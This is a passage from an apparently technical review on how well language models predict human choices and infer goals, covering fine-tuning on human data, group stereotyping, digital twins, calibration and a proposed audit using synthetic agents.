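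Newer models may even be getting worse in this respect. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that tuning a text predictor into an assistant consistently makes its behaviour less human. Untuned models have kept becoming more human-like with each generation, but the loss from tuning has grown. This adds to the earlier evidence that untuned models are the better source of likelihoods.

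The evidence from 2026 supports a narrower claim than the title of Liu and colleagues' paper. Reasoning models choose almost perfectly rationally when the odds are explicit, and current models in general predict too little variety in people's behaviour. None of these newer studies repeats the choices13k test by asking current reasoning models to predict people's gambles, so it is unknown how much the original figure of 0.94 has changed.

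### Training on human choices

The most obvious remedy is to train a language model on people's actual choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced Centaur in 2025. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than theories written for the individual experiments did.

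In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models on Psych-101. With suitable training settings, one much smaller than Centaur, with only 0.6 billion parameters, matched it. They also tested the models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. Their results, converted into geometric means of the probability that a model gave to the choice a participant made, show how much the training helped in each case.

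| Model | New participants, familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best model without this training | 52% | 42% |
| Eight trained models, from worst to best | 58–60% | 36–45% |

Every trained model beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three of the fourteen did so on new ones. The largest model in each family did best on new experiments. These results show that training on human choices helps when the task resembles the training data. Inferring what someone is looking for in a kitchen is very different from predicting choices between laboratory gambles, so a goal-inference system would need data from its own setting or evidence that the training carries over.

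Critics of Centaur dispute what it has learned. *Oh and Gobet* describe two earlier critiques, each based on four experiments, in which the model kept most of its accuracy without the task instructions or with only the person's past choices, so it might just be continuing a pattern of button presses. When Oh and Gobet replaced the details of the stimuli and feedback with placeholders in their own models, the models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training and their predictions fell below chance. This is good evidence that their models use more than the sequence of past choices.

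*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism of thought. This is a strong objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but inferring goals with Bayes' rule requires only accurate probabilities. A greater difficulty is that Centaur learns the probability of a choice given the instructions, the stimuli and the person's history, and its training does not separately vary what the person wants. Accurate predictions therefore do not guarantee that the probabilities would change correctly from one goal to another.

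In *BehaviorBench*, Centaur came second out of 20 at reproducing the spread of human behaviour, but eighteenth at predicting individuals. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two other models on a broader mixture of games, surveys and research papers. This improved the models' predictions of the overall distribution by 46% to 63%, but their predictions of individuals by only 4% to 12%.

A variant trains the reasoning as well as the answer. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) rewards a model when its written reasoning leads to an accurate estimate of the share of people who choose each gamble. This could make chain-of-thought less likely to turn every prediction into an expected-value calculation. However, the method depends on a capable starting model. With a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, it predicted people's choices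 less accurately than ordinary fine-tuning did.

### Training on realistic arithmetic

In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) tried a more unusual remedy by training a tiny language model, Arithmetic-GPT, only on a million arithmetic problems of the kind needed to work out expected values. In one version, the probabilities and amounts of money in these problems appeared about as often as they do in real life, where small amounts are much more common than large ones. Their idea was that people's apparent biases might come from doing approximate arithmetic with familiar numbers.

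Zhu and colleagues then fitted a regression from the model's internal representation of each gamble to people's choices. They compared this regression with several other predictors on the choices13k problems without feedback.

| Predictor | Variation in people's choices explained |
|---|---|
| Llama 3's own probabilities for the two options | 14.2% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% |
| Prospect theory, fitted to the choices | 51.5% |
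| Regression on Llama 3's internal state | 66.2% |
| Regression on Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread numbers | 69.3% |
| Regression on Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 70.8% |
| Neural network trained directly on the choices | 82.7% |

Arithmetic-GPT did very well for a model with 10 million parameters. But training it on realistic numbers instead of evenly spread ones improved its results by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from learning arithmetic at all. Zhu and colleagues also fitted the regression's hundreds of weights to human choices, so the method still needs human data.

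The figures for Llama 3 matter more for goal inference. The probabilities it gave for the two options, which a system would normally use as the likelihood, explained less than half as much as expected value alone. Yet its internal state contained enough information to explain 66.2%. A small correction fitted to recorded human choices might recover much of what those probabilities leave out, with far less computation than retraining the model. Like Centaur, the corrected model would need testing on tasks other than those used to fit it.

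### Telling a model to expect mistakes

Changing the prompt would be even easier. Liu and colleagues tried this by asking GPT-4o to predict what a monkey would choose. With chain-of-thought, the correlation between its predictions and expected value fell to 0.87, from between 0.96 and 0.97 for people described by age and sex. The correlation with people's actual choices rose to 0.63, from between 0.53 and 0.55. The monkey prompt therefore produced better predictions of people's choices, although the predicted choices were still far more rational than the actual ones. Without chain-of-thought, the monkey prompt did not improve the predictions.

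Telling a model that people make mistakes doesn't tell it which ones, and stronger instructions can make its behavior more extreme than people's. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to feel mild fear, it never gambled, whereas frightened people still respond to the size of the prize. Altering the model's internal state to represent fear produced more gradual and human-like changes, but less reliably. Bini and colleagues told models to act as rational investors, but this made their answers only modestly more rational.

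Adjusting how a model samples its answers may be more dependable than adjusting the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that tuning the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and related settings brought the distribution of answers closer to people's more consistently than chain-of-thought did. In some cases, a tuned open model matched a larger commercial one. But researchers have to choose the settings using human data, and more randomness cannot help much when the model's reasoning has already led to one answer. In Liu and colleagues' gambling test, changing GPT-4o's temperature made little difference until it was so high that the model could no longer finish its answers.

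## Group stereotypes and the prediction of individuals

A goal-inference system often has information about a person besides their behaviour, such as their age, sex, country or politics. This can be useful evidence, because groups do differ on average in what they want. A stereotype exaggerates these differences. It can enter the inference through the prior, if the model overestimates how common a goal is in the group, or through the likelihood, if the model treats the same behaviour as different evidence when a member of the group does it.

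### How a stereotype changes the answer

Suppose people who prefer A outnumber those who prefer B by 1.5 to 1 in Ana's group, and Ana does something that is four times as likely if she prefers B. The odds that she prefers B are then 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.73. If the model instead uses group odds of 10 to 1 for A, the odds on B fall to 4 ÷ 10 and the probability to 0.29. The system then concludes that Ana shares her group's supposed preference, although her action was good evidence that she prefers B.

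Observing more of a person's behaviour soon corrects an exaggerated prior, but it corrects a distorted likelihood slowly or not at all. Suppose the model has the right group odds but explains away what Ana does, perhaps by assuming that she is shopping for someone else. It then treats each act as favouring B by only 1.2 to 1. The table gives the probability of B, assuming that her acts are independent given her preference.

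| Acts observed | Correct inference | Group odds exaggerated to 10 to 1 | Each act discounted to 1.2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

A stereotype is also harder to remove from the likelihood than from a separate prior, because it can enter whenever the prompt used to score the behaviour mentions the group.

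Leaving the group out of the prompt may not help, because models also infer it from other details. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated conversations in which users asked three small open models about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, and applied simple classifiers to the models' internal states. When the topics were stereotypically Asian, such as miso soup, the classifier for Google's Gemma 2 labelled the user Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. Some increase is reasonable, and the study has no data on how well such tastes predict a real person's background. The error was clearer when users stated their identity and then discussed interests associated with another group. For white users and several other groups, the classifier picked the stereotyped group in 56–74% of cases and the stated group in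 24–39%.

If a system takes its prior from a model that already has the conversation in its context, it counts the miso soup twice, first in the prior, through the group the model assumes, and again in the likelihood. Asking the model what it assumes is unlikely to reveal this. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked models directly about the user's identity after stereotypical topics came up, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time.

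### How far models exaggerate group differences

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models answer survey questions in the role of real respondents, using prompts that described each respondent's traits, such as age, sex, education and politics. Ten questions came from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers a group label explains. The figure is 0% if every group has the same average answer and 100% if the label determines the answer.

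One question asks whether it is better for everyone if the man works and the woman looks after the home and family. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's answers, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models.

To compare these percentages with the odds in Ana's example, imagine two equally large groups and two possible answers, A and B, each of which half of all people choose. Then:

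share of variation explained = (proportion choosing A in group 1 − proportion choosing A in group 2)²

A share of 10% means a gap of 32 percentage points, so 66% of group 1 and 34% of group 2 choose A. The odds that a member of group 1 chooses A are then 1.9:1. A share of 65% would raise them to about 9:1. For banks, the odds rise from 1.3:1 to 10:1. The conversion is rough because the real questions had more answers and more groups, but it suggests that exaggeration as large as in Ana's example does occur.

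It isn't typical, however. Excluding one model whose answers were mostly unusable, the median excess was between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model, survey and prompt. An excess of 8 points over a true 2% would raise the odds from 1.3:1 to 1.9:1. In Ana's case, that would lower the probability of B from 0.75 to 0.68, a much milder error.

Prompt wording may explain part of the exaggeration. With one prompt, the model had to give a single prediction of how a specific person would answer, which rewards the guessing strategy that Wagner and Abend describe. If 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, the group label explains 4% of the variation in answers. A model that always predicts each group's more common answer will predict that everyone in the first group agrees and nobody in the second does, so the label explains 100% of the variation in its predictions.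 But the median excess for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about as large when it had to give a probability for every answer, so guessing is probably not the whole explanation.

Chen and colleagues also found that Sonnet's single answers misidentified the most extreme group on a question in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Sonnet exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did, so greater capability did not reduce the exaggeration.

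### Large gaps between groups, little variety within them

Other research suggests that models make groups too uniform. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson that found two faults. In "misportrayal", a model playing a member of a group tends to reflect what outsiders think of the group instead of what members say about themselves. In "flattening", the model ignores the differences among members.

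A model can flatten groups and exaggerate the differences between them at the same time. Flattening means understating the variety within a group, while exaggeration means overstating the distance between groups. The following example uses invented numbers for two equally large groups answering on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Group averages | Standard deviation within each group | Standard deviation overall | Variation explained by group |
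|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 and 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 6% |
| Model | 4.5 and 6.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 61% |

The model's groups are twice as far apart, yet its answers vary less overall because they vary so much less within each group. Both errors distort goal inference. The wide gap gives the group label too much influence on the inferred goal, and the narrow spread leaves almost no probability that a member wants something unusual.

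In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people and two small models abstract art and inkblots, and collected the words each picture brought to mind. A classifier then tried to identify from the words which of two groups they came from, such as Republicans or Democrats. With people's own associations, it succeeded 46–60% of the time, which is about chance. It succeeded 57–79% of the time with people's predictions of what members of each group would see, and 71–99.9% with the models' predictions, so both people and models exaggerated the differences between groups. The models' associations were also less varied than people's in every condition, and fine-tuning on the participants' answers did not remove the stereotypes.

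Except for introverts and extroverts, the groups' associations were much harder to tell apart when a model was told it was a member of the group than when it was asked what members would see. Role-play like GOOD's may therefore exaggerate less than asking for a prediction about a type of person. The evidence comes from two older models and an unusual task, so a designer would need to check both wordings.

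Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and had them answer 55 of the survey's questions for each person. They checked whether the model's answers were closer to the centre of the person's group than the person's own answers were. This was true for 81% of people with GPT-5.1 and 83% with Qwen2.5-72B, the model whose answers agreed best with people's. When they replaced a person's answers with those of another member of the same group, the replacements were closer to the centre about half the time.

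A high rate is not necessarily a mistake. A model given only someone's demographics has no information about how they differ from their group, so its best single guess is near the group's centre. The mistake is to treat that guess as a description of the person. Some of the pull towards the centre also did not improve accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding a profile made the answers less like people's own, but still moved them closer to the group's centre for 69% of people.

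### Predicting averages and predicting people

Language models can be good at predicting averages. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 70 US survey experiments, which had tested, for instance, whether a message changes people's opinions. They predicted 469 effects by comparing the simulated answers across conditions. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, describes the correlation with the real results as strong. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and they remained accurate for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended.

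Despite this success, the model may predict individuals poorly. An experimental effect is the difference between two averages, so if the model predicts answers that are one point too favourable for every participant in both conditions, subtraction removes the error. Errors about particular people also partly cancel when thousands of answers are averaged. GPT-4 estimated effects at about twice their real size, which doesn't affect the correlation, because correlation ignores scale, but would matter to anyone using the size of the effect as evidence.

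Digital twins can be used to test how well language models predict individuals. A digital twin is a language model given a detailed record of one real person and instructed to answer as that person would. The largest test is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Each twin ran on GPT-4.1 and had one person's answers to over 500 questions about demographics, personality, mental abilities and economic choices. The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared 1,784 of them with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article.

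In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation measures whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers. The last column converts the correlation into the chance of correctly saying, from the twins' answers, which of two people gave the higher answer, assuming the answers follow bell curves.

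| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation | Two people ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 | 50% |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 | 53% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 | 55% |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 | 56% |

The twins' accuracy of 0.75 is only slightly higher than that of a model with no information about the person. The correlation of about 0.2 is a better measure of what the twins capture about individuals, and it is weak. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Even their average answers were typically off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues estimate that asking ten randomly chosen people would give about as good an average.

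### What the 85% figure means

Agents based on interviews seem to do much better. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, gave the interviews to language-model agents, and had the agents answer the General Social Survey. The agents matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the agents would match 68%.

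Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency can make a weak predictor look strong, though it is fair in that no model can predict a change of mind that looks random. An earlier study of the 500-question twins reported an accuracy of 72%, which was 88% of the participants' own consistency, so their consistency was about 82%. If consistency were the same in the new studies, random answers would score 77% on this scale and a model with no information about the person would score 90%. The interview study measured accuracy differently, so these numbers don't apply to it, but they show why a relative score needs a baseline.

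The interview study also reported a correlation much higher than 0.2. Peng and colleagues explain that the interview study compared one person's answers with the agent's across many questions, whereas they compared many people on one question. A correlation across questions can be high without any knowledge of the individual, because most people rate certain things highly and others poorly. In the survey test by Zhong and colleagues, models given no information about a person still produced correlations of 0.34 to 0.60 across questions. To decide whether Ana wants tea more than Ben does, an assistant needs predictions that correlate with answers across people.

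### Calibration for individuals

A model is calibrated for individuals if about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of preferring A do prefer A, and likewise for every other probability. Testing this means comparing the model's probabilities with people's real choices, whereas the earlier checks tested whether the probabilities were coherent with one another.

To measure calibration, researchers record the predicted probability that each person will choose option A, sort the predictions into bands, and compare the average prediction in each band with the share of people who chose A. They should repeat the comparison within each group, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when groups are pooled. For goal inference, they should also separately examine people whose behaviour goes against their group's tendency, because a stereotype is most harmful in those cases.

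A model that gives everyone the population average is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between people, like the recommender simulator that gave every user the same chance of clicking. Researchers also use scores that measure both calibration and how well a model separates people. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better on both.

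Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second prefer A. The odds are then 1.5 to 1 that a member of the first group prefers A, and 1.5 to 1 that a member of the second does not.

| Probability of A for the two groups | Average prediction | Best guesses that are right | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 (ignores the group) | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
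| 0.60 and 0.40 (correct) | 0.50 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.91 and 0.09 (odds of 10 to 1) | 0.50 | 60% | 0.34 | 1.02 |

The stereotyped model in the last row predicts the overall average exactly, and it predicts as many individuals correctly as the best model. Only the scores show that its probabilities are worse than those of a model that ignores the group.

Chen and colleagues applied such scores to their simulated respondents. For a baseline, they used half of the survey data to build a table of how people with the same demographics had answered, and tested it on people from the other half. On the US questions, log loss was 0.84 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.81 for the table. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 43% and 44% for people's actual answers. Llama 3.1 8B was clearly worse, at 36%.

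The models looked much worse on the international questions when judged by single answers, matching 17–25% of people's answers while the table matched 39%. So a good model's stated probabilities can be nearly as useful as a table of real answers, even when its single guesses are poor. The table requires human answers to the same question, which a system often won't have. When it does, there is little reason to use the model's estimate of the group instead.

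### What a person's own history adds

In the digital-twin study, adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 but had no significant effect on accuracy. Correlation can rise without accuracy improving because twins can rank people correctly and still miss each person's answer. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

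History helped far more on some questions than on others. On one measure of feeling a lack of control, it raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555. Across the studies, correlations were higher for questions about personality than for questions about politics or questions where one answer is more socially desirable. A long record therefore does not always provide useful evidence about a new choice. A summary about a tenth as long worked nearly as well as the full record. Changing the model, including to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, never raised the average correlation above 0.232.

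Even a short record of a person's own values can help predict their other attitudes. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) gave models five values that Turkish survey respondents had expressed and asked the models to predict ten other attitudes. The models scored about 3 points out of 100 higher than they did with demographics alone. However, the score measures how closely the simulated population's answers match the real distribution, so it is only indirect evidence about individuals.

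Replacing the profile with a dialogue made GPT-5.1's answers less stereotyped but also less accurate. Zhong and colleagues found that the share of people whom the model pulled towards their group's centre fell from 81% to 32%. But its answers matched each person's own less closely than they had with the profile, and slightly less closely than with no information at all. Another model had written most of the dialogues from the demographic profiles, so they contained little real evidence of how each person differed from the group.

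### Corrections

Correcting for lack of variety works better than correcting for individual error. In Özkan's tests, models that answered separately for each simulated person produced about half the spread of real answers. Asking for the whole population's distribution in one reply raised the spread to 126–137% of the real one. A further adjustment that kept the average fixed brought one model down to 111% and made its distribution more accurate. Raising the temperature didn't help, because it varies repeated answers for the same person, and the missing variety was between people.

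Inventing details to make people seem more distinct makes predictions about them less accurate. In Özkan's tests, backstories lowered the match with real answers by 10–11 points. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that simulated votes drifted further from real ones as a language model wrote more of each voter's profile. In one simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, the most freely written profiles resulted in every state voting Democratic. A goal-inference system should therefore not invent facts it doesn't have about a person.

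Training language models on human answers improves their predictions of how answers are distributed. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, and their best model's predictions for new studies were 36% closer to the real distributions. This doesn't show that predictions for individuals would improve similarly. In the digital-twin study, neither Centaur nor a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the twins' own dataset beat the best ordinary prompt.

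Researchers who want an average can combine many simulated answers with a few human ones. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, analyse several ways to do this. The basic idea is:

corrected average = average of all the simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in a small matched sample

Like Zerhoudi's correction, this removes the average error, but it changes everyone's answer by the same amount, so it cannot identify which people the model got wrong.

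Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to counter stereotyping by altering the models' internal states. Strengthening the identity that a user had stated worked well. When the user had stated none, pushing the models towards assuming no identity often made their stories and recommendations mention the stereotyped group even more.

An explicit prior offers a simpler remedy, because a designer can replace the model's group odds with measured ones. Raising the model's odds to a single power would be a poor substitute, because by the rough conversion above, the odds for gender roles need an exponent of about 0.3 and those for banks about 0.1. The designer can check for a stereotype in the likelihood by changing only the group label in the prompt and scoring the same behaviour again. If the likelihood ratio changes, the designer needs data on how members of the two groups act on the same preference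 to tell whether the change is correct.

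## Testing the hidden behaviour model with synthetic agents

Changing a group label in a prompt can expose a stereotype, but finding out what a language model assumes about planning, habit or temptation is harder. Nobody knows for certain what a real person wanted, so it can be hard to tell whether the model made a wrong inference or the person was unusual. A synthetic agent avoids this problem because its programmer chose its goal and its errors, and can calculate what an observer should conclude from its actions. An audit could use such agents to recover the behaviour model implicit in a language model's answers. The complete audit is still a proposal, but researchers have carried out parts of it, mostly without varying the agents' flaws.

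### How the audit would work

1. Write a program for each agent, with a goal, a map of its surroundings and one known flaw.
2. Convert its actions into sentences with a fixed template. The template should produce "Ana opens the left cupboard" and never "Ana looks for the tea", which would reveal the goal.
3. Ask the language model for the probability of each action under each possible goal. In separate conversations, show it the actions and ask for the probability of each goal.
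4. Run the agent's own program under every goal to get the true likelihoods, and apply Bayes' rule to get the exact posterior. Compare both with the language model's answers.
5. Write a formula with an adjustable β and an adjustable strength for each flaw. Find the settings that best reproduce the language model's answers, then check them on scenes left out of the fit.

Step 3 collects two kinds of answer because a model can estimate the likelihoods well and still combine them badly. Fitting β only to the model's inferred goals would not distinguish errors in estimating the likelihoods from errors in combining them.

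| Flaw | How to program it | A scene that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Boltzmann formula with a known β | The agent slips less often when one option is much better |
| Short planning horizon | Ignore anything more than two steps away | The agent walks past the turning to a large reward that is three steps away |
| Preference for immediate reward | Divide each reward by 1 + k × the delay | The agent sets out for one place and gives in to a nearer one on the way |
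| False belief | Plan with a map that puts the tea in the wrong cupboard | The agent opens the wrong cupboard, looks inside and tries the other |
| Habit | Repeat a usual action with a fixed probability | The tea moves and the agent still goes to the old place |

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) used agents of this kind. It programmed them with false beliefs and a preference for immediate reward, then inferred their preferences and flaws together from short sequences of actions. In one example, an agent chooses between a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the café is worth 10, the doughnut is worth 6, delays are in minutes and k = 1. At the start, the doughnut is three minutes away and the café five, so their discounted values are 1.5 and 1.7, and the agent sets out for the café. When it reaches the door of the doughnut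 shop on the way, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, still two minutes away, is worth 3.3, so the agent goes in for the doughnut.

An observer who allows only for random error would tend to conclude that the agent prefers doughnuts. The 2015 method also considers the agent's route. If the agent cared little for the café, it would have gone straight to the doughnut shop, whatever its value of k.

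Inexperience would be a useful addition to the list. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an agent that is still finding out what it likes, such as someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. Suppose an observer knows only that the agent's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. They prove that the observer can learn which option is best but not, in general, how much better it is than the others. If a language model confidently states how strongly such an agent prefers an option, that confidence relies on some further assumption.

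### A worked example

Suppose tea is in the left cupboard and coffee is in the right. A program simulating Ana opens the left cupboard out of habit half the time. The rest of the time, it chooses with β = 1 and picks the cupboard with the drink she wants 73% of the time. The true likelihood of "left" is 0.87 if she wants tea and 0.63 if she wants coffee. Suppose a language model whose prompt describes the habit outputs 0.96 and 0.14 instead.

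These two answers are enough to work out the habit and the β that they imply. Let h be the probability of acting from habit, and s the probability of picking the better cupboard otherwise. Then:

P(left | tea) + P(left | coffee) = 1 + h

P(left | tea) − P(left | coffee) = (1 − h) × (2s − 1)

The language model's answers add up to 1.10, so h is 0.10. They differ by 0.82, so s is about 0.96, which corresponds to a β of about 3. The answers therefore fit someone who acts from habit 10% of the time instead of 50%, and who otherwise chooses much more reliably than Ana. Two answers can always fit two unknowns, so the audit would need further scenes to confirm the result.

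Now suppose Ana wants coffee. Over 20 mornings, the program opens the left cupboard about 13 times and the right one 7 times. Observers who start from even odds would reach very different conclusions.

| Observer | Probability of tea after one "left" | Probability of tea after 13 "left" and 7 "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the habit | 58% | 5% |
| Thinks Ana is equally likely to have this habit or none | 64% | 44% |
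| Assumes β = 1 and no habit | 73% | Over 99% |
| Uses the language model's answers | 87% | 97% |

Ana usually chooses the wrong cupboard out of habit, so an observer who ignores the habit becomes more confident in the wrong answer as the mornings go by. The language model's answers allow for a habit, but not one strong enough to prevent the same mistake.

After 20 mornings, the observer who is unsure about the habit is still undecided between tea and coffee, because opening the left cupboard 13 times fits a tea drinker with no habit almost as well as a coffee drinker with one. If the prompt doesn't mention the habit, the language model should be compared with this observer's posterior. Comparing the model with the observer who knows about the habit would penalise it for lacking information it wasn't given.

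### Controls for wording, order and memorised tasks

An effect of the prompt can be mistaken for an assumption about people. The answers in the example might add up to 1.10 because the language model favours the word "left" rather than because it allows for a habit. Describing a habit of going right would distinguish the two explanations. A 10% habit would lower the sum for "left" to 0.90, while a bias towards the word would keep it above 1.

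The audit should also use several neutral phrasings for each action, and describe the agent sometimes as a person and sometimes as a machine. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) found that some models tend to reason more accurately about a person than about an inanimate object. The audit should vary one flaw at a time, since a phrase about one trait can change predictions about another, as it did with highly active film viewers.

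The order of the goals needs shuffling too. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four models tested tended to neglect goals in the middle of a list, and that GPT-4o often favoured the first one.

A language model may also answer a familiar puzzle from memory. Getachew and Saparov avoid this by generating new stories with a program, from a storyboard that specifies who sees what. A stricter control replaces the names of objects and actions with invented ones. Gusmão and colleagues note that this sharply reduces language models' ability to plan. They propose the same test for inferring goals but did not run it. Renaming also stops language models from using the everyday knowledge that makes them attractive as behaviour models, so an audit should include versions with both the original and the invented names.

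Before asking about goals, the audit should check that the model has understood the scene, for example by asking where the tea is and what the agent has seen. If the model has misread the map, its mistakes about goals are not evidence about its β. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that scores on tests about other people's beliefs and intentions rose substantially when a formal planning language took over parsing the story and tracking its events.

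### What researchers have tested so far

In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suggested that language models may assume an agent acts optimally. They showed four language models the recent actions of agents trained by trial and error on seven control tasks, and asked about the next action. In one task, a car in a valley has to build up momentum to climb a hill. For 50 steps of this task, the models judged whether a proposed next action was right. The researchers compared these judgements with what the agent actually did, and a human reviewer also assessed whether the judgements were correct.

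| Model | Correct according to the agent's action | Correct according to the human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 85% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 65% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 60% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 52% | 40% |

The agent sometimes acted illogically, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the models, especially the larger ones, judged its actions by what an optimal agent would do. There is little evidence for this hypothesis. GPT-4o's gap of four points is only two steps out of 50, the other two models' scores moved in the opposite direction, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

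Lu and colleagues also noticed that the models predicted too much caution. Near the end of a run, the agent kept accelerating towards the summit, but the models suggested accelerating the other way to avoid overshooting, however much of the agent's history they were given. An audit that fitted only β could miss this error, because β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action, not its driving style.

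*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* comes closer to steps 3 and 4, because it compares posteriors based on language models' likelihoods with an exact Bayesian calculation. A character walks between rooms to choose one of three restaurants. Whether a restaurant is open is visible only from certain rooms. In one case, the character walks until the Japanese restaurant comes into view, finds it closed, turns back and eats at the Chinese one. The natural explanation is that the character prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. This explanation received 48% of the probability among 20 candidates when GPT-4o supplied the likelihoods, but only 1% when GPT-4o generated the posterior directly.

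When the Japanese restaurant was open and the character turned back anyway, the explanation's probability fell to 0.3%. Three alternatives in which the character had no firm preference, such as choosing at random, together received 42%. GPT-4o's likelihoods can therefore allow for behaviour that serves no strong preference, at least when the listed explanations include that possibility.

Across ten routes, GPT-4o's results correlated at 0.94 with the exact posterior. This is encouraging, but the exact calculation assumed that the character moved to a random room only 1% of the time, and the study did not vary that figure. A language model that assumes every agent rarely moves at random could therefore score as well as one that adjusts to the agent. A model could also be overconfident and still correlate highly with the exact posterior.

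Gusmão and colleagues tested whether models use additional evidence. They gave the models lists of an agent's actions in four planning problems, such as stacking blocks, along with an average of about 14 possible goals. An answer counted as right if the model ranked the true goal first, alone or tied with others.

| Method | Right after seeing about 10% of the actions | Right after seeing all of them |
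|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, an open model | 67% | 97% |
| Conventional program that checks off the steps each goal requires | 45% | 99% |

GPT-OSS-20B's early lead is partly due to the lenient scoring, because it named an average of 4.9 goals as equally likely. It also wrote six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, so longer reasoning may explain some of its advantage. GPT-4o barely benefited from more evidence. Fitting a β to its inferred goals would give a very low value, even if its likelihoods for single actions were reasonable. The study used plans for the true goal, with some actions left out, and did not test agents with habits or false beliefs.

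Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, did use agents with false beliefs, but trained a specialised network instead of testing a language model. Their simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places, some of which they wrongly believe to be closed. After the network inferred a pedestrian's desires and beliefs, the researchers changed one of these inferences and checked how the predicted destination changed. Substituting a different desire shifted the prediction towards places that suited it. Marking a place as closed made it a less likely destination, though the effect was less straightforward. An auditor could run the same test on a language model by editing one sentence of the prompt.

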